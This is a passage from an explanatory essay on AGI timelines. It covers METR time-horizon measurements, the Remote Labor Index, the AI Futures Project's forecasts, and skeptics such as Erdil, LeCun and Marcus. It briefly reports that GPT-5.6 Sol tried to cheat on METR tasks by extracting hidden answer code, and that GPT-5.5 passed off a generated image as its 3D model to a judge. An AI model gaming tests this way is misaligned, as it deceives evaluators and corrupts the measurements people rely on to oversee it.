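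The record does count against one argument for a long wait. Some people thought AGI was far off because they expected AI to struggle for years with hard mathematics and programming. It didn't, so they should now expect AGI sooner, but how much sooner depends on what else AGI requires. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought that AGI required expert-level reasoning, which would take 25 years, and reliable work over months in messy situations, which would take 20. If reasoning takes only five years, the forecast moves from 2047 to 2042, because reliable work still takes until then. If faster progress in reasoning also speeds up progress in reliable work, the date could move much further. Patel summed up the skeptical reading by saying that AI models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Revenue growth is evidence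 against the second half of that claim, since customers were paying far more for AI than even the optimists had forecast.

There are also fewer independent tests here than questions, because much of the error on mathematics and programming has a common cause, the faster progress that began in 2024. A group that misjudged that one development would have missed a dozen questions. Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few forecasts have been resolved to show whose probabilities to trust, and none of the resolved ones is about AGI.

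## What tests of current AI systems show about the time remaining

Nobody can check forecasts of AGI yet, but researchers can measure how much of people's work AI does now and how quickly that is changing. By late 2026, AI could finish software tasks that take an expert about a week, and its success rate on paid freelance projects had risen from almost zero to more than 40% in about a year. It still did worse than competent staff at work that requires judgment.

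Forecasters who expect AGI within two years and those who expect it to take decades mostly accept these measurements. They disagree about whether fast progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to everything else.

### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon describes how hard a task AI can manage, using the time the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR uses self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

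P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h and the 99% horizon is a 99th of it. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 24 minutes. (METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks.)

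*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), includes much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon would grow about 3.3-fold in a year at the earlier rate and about tenfold at the newer one.

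The growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few long tasks to test it on. Even after an expansion of its test set that METR (2026) announced in January, only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more.

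Estimates of how long people take on the tasks are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but none of the recalculations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is harder from some starting lengths than from others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. As a result, horizon growth overstates the progress of earlier models more than that of recent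 ones, whose horizons are already well beyond 30 minutes.

Cheating has become another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

An AI with a 40-hour horizon can't necessarily do a week of somebody's job. METR compares the AI with a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and such people work more slowly than those who know it. In one comparison in the original research, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as its maintainers did. Most jobs also involve other people and have no automatic score.

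### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems by using real freelance jobs, including 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

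The odds of success therefore rose from about 1 in 39 to 0.7, a factor of 27 in roughly 13 months. Another rise of that size would take the score to 95% by the end of 2027. This projection extrapolates from only a few data points, and some of the rise came from better tools. The center now gives each agent more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticizes its work.

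The projects also leave out much remote work. The index excludes jobs that depend on talking to the client or working in a team, so its projects include little of what someone does when managing a department or looking after difficult accounts.

The index also gives reason to be careful with time horizons. On these projects, AI doesn't fail more often at jobs that take people longer. Current models can do in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided that a time horizon would be a poor summary of the results.

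It also tested an AI judge in place of the human judges. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and agents are still weak at using such programs.

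### Mathematics and text prediction

AI has gone furthest in mathematics. In November 2026, it was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem in 2012 as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. The proof and OpenAI's solution to another Millennium Prize problem in September together refute the idea that current methods can only rearrange what people already know.

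AI's success in mathematics is limited evidence of how soon it will do other jobs. Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check every attempted proof, provided it is written in a suitable form. But a school principal who changes the timetable may wait years to learn whether it was a good idea, and even then can't be sure what caused the result.

Text prediction also improved unusually fast in 2026. Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict the next word or word fragment. The model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word or fragment that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026)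 calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The faster rate may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is plausible, but catching up may not explain the whole increase. Two missed years at the old rate would add only 0.044, while nine months at the new rate adds about 0.12. The old rate might have been higher without the stall, though, so these numbers don't rule out the explanation.

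A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into better work. Kaplan points out that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Broad indexes of AI ability showed no jump to match the drop in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

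### What AI still does badly

METR's November tests included work that a computer can't score. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. But the models are improving. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These grades are too coarse for anyone to calculate a doubling time.

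*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two had the highest scores on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single scale.

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' use of AI are also mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex programming tasks involved in running trained models.

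Learning on the job is probably part of the difference. A new employee learns who to ask, which files are out of date and what the boss dislikes. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can keep such lessons only in notes or in the text it is working with. Longer memories and better notes help, but nobody has shown how much they can help. METR's tasks don't reveal this weakness because the people METR times are also new to the project.

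Robots are further behind. The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated household chores, scored 26% even with credit for partly finished tasks. Robots may have improved in the year since, but a simulated kitchen is also easier than a real one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other fields and found that the time horizon of self-driving cars doubled only about every 20 months. Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, still describes this part of AI quite well.

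### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts two main milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task and so could automate all white-collar work. This second milestone is close to AGI under most definitions, though it leaves out physical work.

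In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027. They each give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.7, so Lifland and colleagues infer that AI was already making AI research about 1.7 times as fast.

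They turned this into dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each ECI point | July to December 2027 |
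| Use the full model, keeping only the runs that fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model simulates a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, which produces better AI sooner. Lifland and colleagues don't know exactly how strong each link in the loop is, so they run the model many times with different values. For the last row, they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up research by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when those runs reached the milestone.

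The five methods agree partly because they use much of the same evidence. Even in its most aggressive version, the full model's latest forecast, made less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. This surprise could mean that the model was too cautious, which is how its makers interpreted it, or that METR's estimate is too high. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

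A change in training method is a serious alternative explanation for the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason with reinforcement learning. AI agents weren't good enough then to have caused this. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, perhaps because it was catching up with the same method. If so, the speedup happened once at each company and isn't a sign that AI has started to speed up its own development.

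Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that the report makes short timelines more likely but doesn't think an explosion of progress is inevitable. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on large numbers of chips. If those experiments take up a fraction b of the time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research can become at most 1/b times as fast. Research has already doubled in speed, so b is at most a half, but it could still be a fifth, which would limit the speedup to five times. Extra chips or better-chosen experiments would raise the limit.

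The companies themselves expect somewhat later dates. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a large step forward on tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

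### How the project's dates have moved

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. By that November he said "around 2030". Progress had been fast, but slower than in the most aggressive scenarios. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) explains that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by August. AI systems did not reach it, even though companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning.

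FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compared published forecasts from about a dozen researchers and forecasting groups. During 2025, many moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he expected one in 2027.

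The changes in the median of these forecasts were small compared with the stated uncertainty. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's range ran from 2027 to 2195. Someone with that range already considers both an arrival next year and a wait of more than a century possible, so moving the median by two or three years in response to new evidence isn't a reversal. Critics could still say, with some truth, that the forecasts follow the latest news. FutureSearch remarks that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their next change will go.

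That range is also so wide that the headline date conveys little. Most of the change in November came from one report about one company. If further evidence supports nostalgebraist's explanation, the dates should move later again.

### Erdil on missing abilities and bottlenecks

Ege Erdil made the most detailed case that AGI will take decades in two places in 2025, the essay *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* and an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. He argues that a worker needs many abilities and that AI acquires them one at a time. He doesn't think AI is overhyped or that there is anything machines can't do.

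By his count, AI had gained roughly one major new ability every three years over the previous decade: playing difficult games, then using language, then reasoning. Each came after an enormous increase in training compute. He thought AI still lacked several other abilities, such as pursuing a goal coherently over a long period and dealing with an unfamiliar environment. At that rate, AI would gain four or five more by 2040.

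The computing power used to train AI systems can't keep growing at its recent rate of four- or fivefold a year. At fourfold, ten more years would multiply it by about a million, and nobody could pay for that unless the economy had already been transformed. If new abilities depend on more computation, they should arrive more slowly once spending levels off.

Erdil also doubts that automated researchers would quickly solve the problem, because more thinking helps only up to a point if progress depends on experiments, chips and real-world data. He thinks the economy works the same way. The Industrial Revolution needed far more than horsepower, and a world with unlimited intelligence would still be short of power plants, machinery and experience.

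He has moved his forecast earlier. In 2025 he expected AI to be able to do all remote work by about 2045. In 2026 his median estimate for full automation, which sounds like a more demanding standard, was 2040.

The weakest part of his argument is the count of abilities, since someone else could divide the same history into two steps or ten. Week-long software tasks also require some of the coherence he thought was missing in 2025. His point about bottlenecks is stronger. METR's estimate rules out only its most extreme version, in which a shortage of computing power would have prevented even a doubling in speed.

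### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and people adopting those products and reorganizing their work around them. The later steps can happen only as fast as institutions change, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

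One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Discovering such failures takes time and real patients, and hospitals have good reasons not to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that passing the bar exam shows only that a model can do the parts of a lawyer's job that are easiest to test.

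Most of this concerns when AI will change the economy, not when somebody will build AGI. But slow adoption could delay AGI itself if AI has to learn some kinds of work by doing them. A developer can generate millions of programming exercises, but for real negotiations or hospital shifts it would have to wait for customers to let AI take part. This is a good reason to expect uneven progress, and it fits the results so far. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, but cautions that it may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

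In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. They agreed that AI would probably soon get top marks on most existing tests, and that if someone built and deployed strong AGI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. Their remaining dispute is over how likely rapid AGI is. Newsroom America reports that, a year later, Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them.

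### LeCun and Marcus on language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn from descriptions of the world and never build a good model of the world itself, so they can't plan by predicting what their actions will do. At the end of 2025, he left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that trains models on video and other sensor data to predict an abstract summary of what happens next.

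He has also given a mathematical argument. If a model has a chance e of making a fatal mistake with each word, its chance of getting through n words is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each word, a 1,000-word answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer almost never is. This calculation is correct if errors are independent and the model can't fix them. But current agents run their code, see that it fails and try again. An agent that succeeds at half of its week-long tasks writes far more than 10,000 words on each, so the rate of errors it leaves uncorrected must be far below 0.1% per word.

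LeCun's objection to learning mainly from text is more persuasive for robots than for office work. Even if he is right about both, AGI may not be decades away. He used to talk about decades, but in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". He expects a new method to achieve this, which he is trying to build.

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training examples. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules, as a calculator does. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". In 2025 he pointed out that the newest models did much better when they could write and run programs, and took this as support for combining the two approaches.

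Marcus was arguably right about hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic methods. A language model that searches for a proof while a program checks each step is close to what he had recommended. But this weakens the case that human-level AI is far away. If such a combination was what AI lacked, companies have already started using it, and the results in mathematics came much sooner than he expected.

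He has also made a bet that will test his other doubts. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, gave him ten-to-one odds that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, making a Nobel-caliber discovery and mastering almost any new video game within hours. They cover such a wide range of abilities that either man would find it hard to explain away a loss.

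### From checkable tasks to the rest of work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides the best numbers on how much progress on tests carries over to real work. Naam compared time horizons estimated from test scores with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. His other figures imply that the real horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

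Part of the gap may be artificial. Some of employees' requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out. If 15% are, AI has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Anthropic may also be ahead of both companies, and it hasn't published comparable data. Still, these explanations would have to account for a factor of more than 30, which seems unlikely.

The effect on timelines depends on whether the gap between the tests and real work is growing. If it stays at a factor of 33, that is about five doublings, and at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would be 18 months behind the tests. That delay hardly matters to whether human-level AI is decades or centuries away. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than expected from the tests. If that continues, the tests are a poor guide to when AI will do whole jobs, but four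 months of data from one company are too little to tell whether it will.

To see what each rate of progress would imply, suppose that AI can do a remote worker's job once it handles projects that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, with 80% reliability. Getting there from 12 minutes would take a 10,000-fold increase in project length, or a little over 13 doublings.

| If the real horizon doubles every | Time needed |
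|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's latest trend) | 4 years |
| 7 months (METR's trend since 2019) | 8 years |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 20 months (self-driving cars) | 22 years |
| 7.5 years | 100 years |

The target is arbitrary, and someone could reasonably make it ten times as demanding, but that would add only about three doublings. Even at the slow pace of self-driving cars, the wait would then be less than thirty years. For the wait to last a century, progress on real work would have to become more than ten times slower than METR's long-term trend and stay that slow for generations.

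Progress could also stop completely before AI gets that far. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect at least some slowing. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a tiny share of their computing budgets, but they can't keep up that pace once it takes up a large share.

But a century-long stall would require several things to go wrong together. Spending on chips would have to level off before AI became good enough to pay for more, and algorithms would have to stop improving. AI that already speeds up research would have to contribute little to finding new methods, as would several generations of human researchers, including those working on LeCun's approach or on brain emulation. A lasting worldwide ban could have the same effect even if none of this happened.

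A long wait is most plausible for physical work. None of these calculations covers it, and a definition such as FAOL requires machines that can do a plumber's or a nurse's job for less than the worker earns. There is little training data for skilled movement, and robots have to be manufactured and repaired. These are good reasons to expect full automation years or decades after AI can do office work. It is harder to see why these problems would take centuries to solve, particularly if AI could by then do the engineering.
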